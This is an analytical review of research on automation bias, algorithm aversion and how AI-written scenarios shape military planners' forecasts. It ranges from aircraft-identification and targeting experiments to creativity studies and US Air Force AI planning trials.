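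Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both cost lives. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which American Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and crews relied on the automatic settings. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, on the other hand, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected that, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

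### The aircraft task

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Respondents learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's, practised five times with feedback, and then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. After most answers, a "team member" made a recommendation and the respondent could change their answer. The researchers randomly described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They also randomised whether the advice was right.

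People switched their answers after 23% of recommendations. Advice that is right at random contradicts a person's first answer about half the time. Assuming that hardly anyone abandoned an answer the adviser had just confirmed, people switched a little under half the time when the adviser disagreed with them. They had good reason to want help, since they got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got 50%.

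How often people switched their answers on AI advice also varied with how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners distrusting AI, people who know a little overestimating it, and people who know a lot relying on it about the right amount. But the rate includes people who followed good advice to the right answer, so it doesn't measure automation bias alone, and the experts who switched least may have been ignoring good advice.

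Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this job, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The next experiment gives some reason to doubt the second claim.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

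The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the answer against a picture guide. Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice counted as automation bias, and failing to switch after correct advice counted as algorithm aversion.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
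| Counted as algorithm aversion, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

The gap in automation bias between cadets and the public is probably wider than the table shows. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, while the public got 52% right. If both groups did about as well in the scored rounds, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about one time in ten, compared with one time in three for the public.

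The aversion figures are much less useful, because they seem to include people who had no reason to switch. The cadets had 516 of these rounds, so the AI's advice was right in about 258. Judging by their practice scores, the cadets' own first answers would have been wrong in only about 60 of those. Yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. Most of these must be cases where cadets gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI, and kept it. The study therefore can't support its conclusions that aversion was far more common than automation bias, or that the cadets were as averse as the public. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

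Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting tested advisers more would be sensible in real life, but the advisers described as extensively tested in this experiment were no more accurate than the others. The same habit would make officers vulnerable to unsupported claims about a model's testing.

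### Whether training made the difference

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education probably helped. West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and how to work with AI, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. But the researchers say they cannot prove training was the cause, and other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public sample came from nine countries, and the adjusted figures do not control for nationality. West Point also selects its students, who may have been more careful than average before they arrived.

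The adjusted analysis gives some evidence that lessons about AI did not cause the gap between cadets and the public. The gap remained after adjusting for knowledge of AI, and people who knew more about AI were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. General military training, selection, or cadets taking the task more seriously could still explain the gap.

The training was not randomly assigned, so the study doesn't justify the Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz was more careful, telling the outlet that such training "could be effective" but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". A convincing test would train a random half of a group of officers and compare the two halves.

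### Israeli personnel and a targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real AI system that supports military targeting, and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He calls the research "a single study with clear limitations".

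The gap shows that participants did not favour the machine over human officers, but it does not show that they would have caught the machine's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 80% of the targets that human analysts recommend and 70% of those that an AI recommends, which would look like aversion to the AI. If half of the AI's targets were mistakes and the officers approved 70% of those too, they would also have a serious problem with automation bias.

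It is hard to say whether the added explanations improved decisions, because approving more of a system's targets is an improvement only if the extra targets are legitimate. *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations also made people evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. However, Kahn and colleagues warn that some explanations, including overly simple ones, can make misplaced trust more likely. This is a particular risk with language models, which can write a plausible explanation for almost any forecast.

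People may also behave differently in an experiment than in a war. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, contrasted the study's results with reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Even so, an officer with a long queue of targets and a commander waiting for results has more reasons to accept a recommendation than a survey participant has.

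### Australian cadets and labelled video

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) reports a 2024 experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while playing the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon. They were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels significantly changed how often the cadets made the correct decision.

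The decisions were hard enough that accurate labels could have prevented many mistaken shootings. In one set of clips, the published estimates imply that cadets were right about 93% of the time when the person approaching held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when he held a camera. Dobos and colleagues suggest that cadets ignored the labels because the instructions warned that the labels might be wrong, or because people trust their own eyes. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect because it had so few participants.

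### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. Horowitz and Kahn counted changed answers, Kahn and colleagues counted changes to wrong answers, the Israeli team compared approval of machine and human intelligence, and Dobos and colleagues counted correct decisions. An officer could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

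The direction of the advice also affects how caution appears in the results. In the Israeli experiments, accepting the system's intelligence meant approving a strike, so people who were especially cautious about using machines in decisions to kill would look averse to the algorithm. If the system had advised against strikes, the same caution could have made them look deferential to it. In the aircraft task, the adviser could call a plane either friendly or hostile, so caution did not consistently favour accepting or rejecting the advice.

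Higher stakes probably increase aversion as well. The best evidence comes from the Israeli experiments, where the gap was larger when more civilians were at risk. This comparison doesn't depend on differences between studies. Skill seems to matter less. In the nine-country survey, people who did better in practice were only slightly less likely to switch, so the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft probably explains little of their resistance to bad advice.

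### From identifying targets to judging intentions

An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and someone with the picture guide can often check which within seconds. A planner who asks a model whether Beijing will blockade Taiwan has no comparable way to check the answer, and may take days to reach a judgement. Some of these and other differences between the tasks could increase reliance, while others could reduce it.

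| How judging an adversary differs | Likely effect on reliance | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The planner can't check the answer | More | People switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder aircraft rounds |
| The planner has hours or days | Less | The aircraft task varied time only from 7 to 10 seconds, and changed the difficulty too |
| A forecast doesn't directly kill anyone | More | Aversion in Israel was greatest when expected civilian harm was high |
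| The model has usually been right before | More | A review of automation studies |

The last row may matter most for warning of an attack. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A model that forecasts "no attack" every month will usually be right for years, so the staff could have more confidence in it than ever by the time an attack is coming.

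A yes-or-no answer can also hide much of a machine's influence. A cadet who goes from 95% sure that a plane is friendly to 55% sure keeps the same answer, so the aircraft task records no effect. But a planner should prepare very differently when their estimate of the chance of an attack rises from 5% to 45%. People who rarely switch answers may therefore still give substantial weight to numerical advice.

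The West Point experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert. Respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Errors of omission may be the more important kind for planners, who could overlook the possibility that an opponent will seize an outlying island because a model's forecast left it out.

Military organisations can also decide how much their members rely on machines. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy pilots, who are instructed to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the aircraft more safely. A headquarters could likewise tell its staff to start from a model's forecast. If the forecast were poor, well-trained officers could make bad plans just by following procedure,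 and an experiment on individuals would not reveal the problem.

No experiment described here tests whether soldiers or planners change their judgement of a foreign government's intentions after seeing an AI forecast. The Australian cadets judged whether a person they could see had hostile intent, and the labels identified only objects. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are much closer to the planners in question, about AI for strategic decisions. The officers said they would trust AI more if it was precise, had a non-lethal purpose and left humans some control, and if there was international oversight, but they might act differently with a forecast in front of them.

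*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that is closer in subject. Participants face a situation like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. They see an AI system's assessment that a nuclear attack is likely, along with other early-warning evidence. The thesis reports evidence of automation bias. But the participants judge whether an attack has already begun, which radar could soon confirm or rule out, whereas a planner often has to forecast a decision that the opponent has not yet made.

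## Whether written scenarios narrow what people consider

A written scenario can make the outcome it describes seem likelier than the evidence justifies, and it can keep a planner from considering other outcomes. Either effect can occur without the other. After reading a model's story about a blockade of Taiwan, one planner might raise their estimate of the chance of a blockade from 5% to 20% but still prepare for five other Chinese moves. Another might keep the estimate at 5% but never think of the other five moves.

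Psychologists have decades of evidence for the first effect. Evidence for the second comes mainly from people who used AI to write stories, invent products or sketch designs. It is still unknown whether scenarios written by models narrow the range of adversary actions a planning staff considers, because no published experiment seems to have compared that range between planners who were given a model's scenarios and planners who were not.

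### Why adding a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The combination cannot be likelier than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. Yet the typical estimate for the combination was more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman published the result in 1983 in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* and called this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy.

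| Who estimated | Outcome | Outcome alone | Added cause | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US–Soviet break in relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

These averages are geometric means, which stop a few very high estimates from dominating.

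One objection is that people may read "a break in relations" as "a break without an invasion". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the experiment, answers that each group saw only one of the two statements, so the forecasters had nothing to contrast it with. But for the same reason, no individual forecaster contradicted themselves. Those who read only about the break may not have thought of Poland, in which case the scenario gave the other group useful information and the first group's 0.14% was the worse estimate. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which group was further from the truth.

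Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance of happening, and a break in diplomatic relations has a 30% chance if it does. The chance of both is 0.3%, but someone who starts from the 30% and adjusts too little might end up at 2%. They would be anchoring on a number they produced themselves while reading the story.

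Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. One group ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than another group ranked "killed one of his employees", although the second statement covers every possible motive. Scenarios about adversaries almost always include a motive, because a story without one would seem badly written.

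Stories also favour plans that work over plans that fail. Suppose a Chinese operation needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of succeeding if the previous ones have. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, but each step in the written account looks likely. Now suppose a different outcome could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 4% chance. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, but each route looks far-fetched and nobody would write all ten stories. A planner who judges by the stories will think the first outcome much more likely than the second.

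Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome was feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but were highly misleading as the main way to estimate that probability. Language models may have a similar weakness, since in Lu's study o3's forecasts were less accurate when it wrote them into a fictional conversation.

### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

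A story can make its ending seem more likely even without an added cause. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. Having to explain the imagined result as well made no difference, which suggests that being able to picture an outcome was enough.

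In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the experiment found no such effect on predictions of the team's record. A single experiment on football is weak evidence about military forecasts, but it suggests that imagining an outcome may affect some predictions about the same future more than others.

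Later work has mostly confirmed the main finding. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe research in which merely specifying an outcome made people think it more likely, especially when they had to imagine or explain it first. Tešić and Hahn also describe consistent evidence that an explanation raises confidence in an event, and note that people find simple explanations more believable. This matters because language models can produce a simple, fluent explanation for almost any outcome a planner names.

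*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, offers a reason for the effect that applies closely to military planning. To explain or imagine something, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they seek, all at the expense of the alternatives. Koehler argues that any task requiring people to treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it.

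To plan against an enemy course of action, officers have to assume while they plan that the enemy will take it. If Koehler is right, officers who spend two days working out how to break a blockade will end up thinking a blockade is more likely than they did before, even without new evidence. A staff could avoid some of this effect by recording its probabilities before the planning starts.

It might also help planners to ask a model for the opposite scenario, such as why Beijing would decide against a blockade. In research that Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues review, giving reasons against a favoured hypothesis changed people's confidence more than giving reasons for it, perhaps because people seldom think of objections without prompting. But the people in those experiments came up with the reasons themselves, and reading a model's reasons may have less effect.

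### Experts whose probabilities added up to 158%

Tetlock tried a fuller version of the exercise on political experts and found that it could make their forecasts incoherent. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan, the experts imagined many ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when only one can happen. Afterwards, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average.

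After reading each vivid story, the experts gave its ending a higher probability, but they did not lower the probabilities of the other endings enough to compensate. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that more detailed scenarios made the problem worse. The effect was greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. It was also greater for specialists than for experts from other fields, perhaps because specialists can fill in a story more convincingly.

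The forecast of Beijing's most forceful step over six months shows what such a total does to a planner. In this invented example, a staff reads a scenario about each of the four outcomes and revises its probabilities one at a time:

| Outcome | Before reading | After reading | Divided by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Seizure of an outlying island | 2% | 18% | 11% |
| Large exercise | 35% | 60% | 38% |
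| Nothing out of the ordinary | 60% | 60% | 38% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The simplest correction is to divide every figure by the total, which makes them add up to 100% but leaves the estimates distorted. The chance of a blockade is still more than four times what it was, and the chance of a quiet six months has fallen from 60% to 38%, although nobody learned anything that made it less likely. A quiet six months makes a dull story, so its figure never rose, and dividing by the larger total reduced it.

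Another method is to first estimate the chance of a quiet six months from past cases, then divide only the remainder among the other outcomes. If the staff keeps that chance at 60%, the other three outcomes split the remaining 40% in the ratio 20:18:60. A blockade then gets about 8%, an island seizure 7% and an exercise 24%. The scenarios still affect how the staff divides the 40%, but they can no longer increase it. This works only if past cases are a good guide, which they won't be if Beijing has just changed its policy.

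Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. According to LeCompte, when the experts saw their totals and corrected them, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions from the exercise, much as the last column of the table does. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but the scenarios affected them the most. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow found a related difference in how experts think about history. Those with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject claims that events had nearly turned out differently.

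Caplan reports that the exercise made forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for things that didn't happen. LeCompte calls the evidence limited. That seems right, because Canada did not break up, so any exercise that raised the probability of a break-up would have made forecasts less accurate. The same exercise in January 2022, on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, would probably have improved many forecasts. Probabilities that add up to more than 100% are clearly a mistake whatever happens, but two topics are too few to show that imagining change usually makes people less accurate.

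Intelligence analysts make similar mistakes. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* found that analysts who had recently learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method of listing several explanations and comparing the evidence against each, were slightly less accurate and less consistent than colleagues who used no particular method. Both groups were prone to "unpacking" effects, in which the probability people give to an event changes when the event is split into parts. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities afterwards so that they added up, then averaging across analysts, worked better and cut the average error by 61%.

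### When several scenarios help

Government agencies in the US and France began using scenario planning in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell took it up in the late 1960s. It is meant to keep planners from fixing on a single future, and some evidence suggests that it works. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares after working with scenarios. For example, a manager who was sure that next year's market share would be between 18% and 22% might widen that range to between 14% and 27%. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios make unlikely futures seem more plausible than they should, and that this bias helps people who are too sure of one future.

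But a 1996 study by Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. After reading one or more scenarios, psychology students became more confident in forecasts of things like the world's population in 50 years. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests two reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects, and his study had no control group, while Kuhn and Sniezek's did. The two studies also measured confidence differently, one by the width of a range and the other by people's stated confidence in a single number.

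Phadnis and colleagues then tested scenarios on experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments. Each expert read one scenario about the next 30 years, spent a morning discussing it with others who had read it, and judged each investment. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared their conclusions.

At the port where Phadnis and colleagues measured confidence most precisely, experts changed 69.5% of their judgements over the whole exercise. Their average confidence hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814, because some became more confident and others less. Looking only at the average would therefore miss the scenarios' effect.

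The morning session more closely resembles a planner reading one scenario from a model. When experts changed their judgement of an investment, they usually moved in the direction their scenario favoured. When the scenario made an investment useful, 63% of changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When it made an investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had started out certain, and who may have most needed to reconsider, changed their judgements only about half as often as average.

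In another workshop, experts preferred more flexible plans after seeing several scenarios. The share who wanted to commit to specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. This is encouraging for planners, because it is sensible to keep options open when they are uncertain about an opponent. But none of the workshops had a control group, and a day's discussion with other experts might have had the same effect without scenarios. The experts also chose from the researchers' list of options, so the result does not show that scenarios helped them think of more.

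These studies suggest that the number of scenarios matters a great deal. If the staff in the example above had read only the blockade story, their figures would have been 20%, 2%, 35% and 60%, which add up to 117%. Dividing each by that total would put a blockade at 17% and the seizure of an island at under 2%. With four stories, the blockade ends at 13% and the island at 11%. When people read several scenarios, the gains partly offset each other, so no single scenario gains as much, but together they still reduce the probability given to the quiet outcome.

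How people use the scenarios probably matters too. If planners overestimate how much they know about a quantity, such as how many ships Beijing could send, stories that widen their range of estimates are likely to help. Asking for a separate probability after each story is riskier, because nothing stops the total probability from rising. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach that uses scenarios to set out several futures and forecasting methods to put explicit probabilities on events. That approach fits the evidence well, as long as the forecasters give probabilities to all the outcomes together.

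### When the list of ideas gets shorter

A staff that corrects all its probability estimates can still miss an outcome that nobody listed. Experiments on creative work suggest that language models could make such omissions more likely, even while they improve each person's work.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, had 293 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by people who could get up to five AI ideas scored about 8% higher for novelty than stories by people who worked alone, and 9% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher could develop the idea into a book. But the stories written with AI ideas were roughly 10% more similar to one another than those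 written without.

A planning staff could see the same pattern in its lists of enemy actions. Suppose ten planners working alone each list four things Beijing might do, and together they name 14 different actions. With a model's help, each lists six sensible actions, but the lists overlap so much that they cover only eight in total. A manager who checked the lists one at a time would see that each had improved, but not that the commander now had six fewer actions to consider. This is separate from the way numerical forecasts converge after people see the same machine estimate, since planners can agree on a blockade's probability while disagreeing about what else is possible.

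The overlap can be much larger than 10%. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments, including one in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% in the comparison group. Nine people working separately gave their toys the same name.

AI can also keep people close to an example they have already seen, which designers call fixation. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues gave 60 people an example and asked them to sketch new designs. Those who used an AI image generator stayed closer to the example than those without help, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original. A planner who gives a model last year's scenario and asks for alternatives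 might similarly get variations on it, though sketching and military planning are very different tasks.

Stories, toys and sketches have no right answer, so variety is part of the goal. Variety is less valuable in a list of adversary actions if the extra actions are absurd. If the six actions that disappeared from the staff's list were all physically impossible, the model would have improved the list. None of these experiments can distinguish that improvement from the loss of a real danger, such as the seizure of an outlying island.

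### Getting variety back

A better prompt can restore much of the variety in a model's suggestions. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared many ways of asking GPT-4 for new products for students. Ordinary prompts produced a less varied pool of ideas than groups of people did, but a prompt that took the model through the task in steps produced nearly as much variety as the human groups. The study tested only what GPT-4 wrote, and people who read a varied list might still all choose the same two items from it.

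Using several models may add less variety than it seems. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models. The models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were. This fits the forecasting results, in which GPT-5, Gemini and Kimi largely duplicated one another but Grok added something different. A staff that wants variety should check whether its models give different answers, not just how many it has.

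Thinking alone first is the remedy with the most direct support. *Timing Matters* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) had 60 people think of ideas for a piece of writing, either with a language model from the start or on their own first. Those who used the model from the start came up with fewer original ideas. The study is small, but the remedy takes little effort. Thinking alone won't produce actions that nobody on the staff would have thought of, which is where a model could be most useful, so it makes sense to ask the model afterwards what the staff's list is missing.

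All three remedies were aimed at creative tasks. It is unknown whether they would widen a list of adversary actions, and they would not stop a deployed planning tool from filtering out options before anyone sees them.

### Strategy and foresight tasks

Research on business strategy is closer to planning, but it has mostly measured whether models are accurate, not whether using them narrows what people consider. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared models with 346 managers and three trained investors at predicting which of 30 technology ventures would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The fundraising was still under way, so nobody could have known the answers.

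The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked about 79% of pairs of ventures correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human and 50% for guessing. Combining the managers' judgements with a model's did no better than using the best model alone.

On a task like this, a staff might do well to let the model narrow the choice. But the 30 ventures were a fixed list. A planner's list of enemy moves isn't fixed, so a model could be excellent at ranking the moves it is given and still leave out the one that happens. Unlike Kickstarter backers, an enemy may also hide its intentions or change its plans in response to a prediction.

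Csaszar and colleagues cite two experiments on how people think when they use such tools. Kanis and colleagues (2026) found that using a language model could substantially change how broadly and deeply people understood a strategic decision without necessarily making their predictions more accurate, particularly when time was short. Camuffo and colleagues (2026) found that the design of the tool affected whether people evaluated its answers critically or just accepted them. If that also applies to planners, two staffs using the same underlying model through differently designed tools could end up with very different ranges of options.

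Csaszar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which business students who considered more factors were better at predicting which Kickstarter ventures would succeed. Those students may simply have been more able or more careful, so the study doesn't show that making people consider more factors would improve their forecasts.

### When the prediction is about the reader's own choice

The most recent evidence that AI predictions narrow people's thinking comes from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), which reports four experiments with 1,305 participants in total. In all four, the predictions were about what the participants themselves would do, rather than what an adversary would do.

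In the main experiments, participants could take two boxes or only the second. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants did not know the prediction, but they did know that the contents were already fixed. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more. (The task is a version of Newcomb's paradox, a long-standing puzzle in decision theory.)

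| Experiment | Predictor or random device | Share who gave up the sure reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | AI | 41% |
| First | Random wheel | 26% |
| Second | AI, no conversation beforehand | 45% |
| Second | AI, after a conversation | 42% |
| Second | Random device, with or without trial draws | 15% |

Over 40% of people gave up the dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had filled the box. The supposed prediction therefore accounts for 15 percentage points in the first experiment and about 28 in the second. There was no real prediction. In the first experiment, the program always "predicted" that people would take only Box B, so everyone who did got $3 when they could have had $4.

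Naito and Shirado argue that this can be a reasonable choice for someone who treats their own decision as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, this kind of reasoning makes the two choices equally good when:

3q = 1 + 3(1 − q), so q = 2/3

In the second experiment, participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, slightly below the two-thirds threshold. At 62%, taking only Box B is worth $1.86 by this reasoning and taking both boxes is worth $2.14. Participants who left the dollar behind did not give clearly higher accuracy estimates than those who took both boxes. Some may have put the AI's accuracy above two-thirds, but the average estimate is too low to justify leaving the dollar, even by the reasoning that favours doing so.

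Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. In a third experiment, participants read about situations such as deciding whether to attend a second job interview when the first company had already predicted whether they would. They gave up the extra option in 36.6% of cases when a human expert had made the prediction, 26.7% when an AI had, and 10.6% when there was no prediction. People were therefore responding more to apparent authority than to anything special about AI, at least in these imagined situations. The experiments with money did not involve human experts.

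In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each. When it always predicted that they would take both boxes, 31% still took only Box B in the final round, twice the share who did so with the random device in the second experiment. Naito and Shirado present this as an effect that persists after repeated wrong predictions. However, the AI was wrong only when a participant took one box, so those who had already switched to taking both saw it predict correctly.

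Naito and Shirado's results are good evidence that people may give up a useful option because they think something has predicted their behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that people imagine fewer futures, because Naito and Shirado inferred that from a choice between two options and did not count the possibilities people had in mind. The closest parallel in military planning would be a commander who drops a plan after hearing that the enemy has an AI that predicts American decisions. The commander might be right to drop it, because an enemy could still move its forces in response to a prediction, whereas the contents of Box B were already fixed.

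## What trials in planning staffs have measured

Trials in headquarters and staff colleges have mostly measured how fast models produce plans and how many of those plans would work. None of the trials described here counted how many different enemy actions a staff considered with and without a model, or checked a model's predictions against what an opponent then did. But they show how officers use models in something close to real planning, which the experiments with stories and toys could not.

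Armed forces have adopted the tools without waiting for better evidence. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) describes how US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used Claude in Operation Epic Fury through the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. NATO announced in August 2026 that its own Maven system was fully operational, and about 550 people have used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). Yet Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users.

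Another project, Thunderforge, is specifically for planners. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract for a prototype in March 2025, and that the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would receive it first. Its AI agents are meant to critique war plans and flag weaknesses that the planners missed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) describes plans to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

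A military exercise would be a good place to compare predicted enemy moves with actual ones. However, the figure that Scale AI, the contractor, advertises for Thunderforge is a 36% cut in planning time, which doesn't measure predictive accuracy. The figure appears in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, the company's advertisement for an e-book. The advertisement doesn't explain what the company timed or what it used for comparison.

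### The Air Force's planning sprints

The US Air Force has published more detail about its two-week experiments in Las Vegas, which it has run since 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and a military coding team build AI tools, and battle managers, who direct forces during a fight, try them in a simulated battle. The first round focused on working out what could be done about a target or a friendly unit, the second on matching weapons to targets, and the third on building full courses of action. A later experiment, MASH, combined the three steps.

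| Experiment | People without the tools | With the tools | Soundness of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Baseline run | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Some options unusable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% sound for the best tool, 48% for people |
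| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | Not reported |

Most of these figures come from the Air Force's own releases, written by Deb Henley of its public affairs staff. Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that in the first round, battle managers fought one scenario with their usual methods and then a similar one with the tools. Because the tools always came second, practice could account for some of the improvement, though probably not for most of a sevenfold gain.

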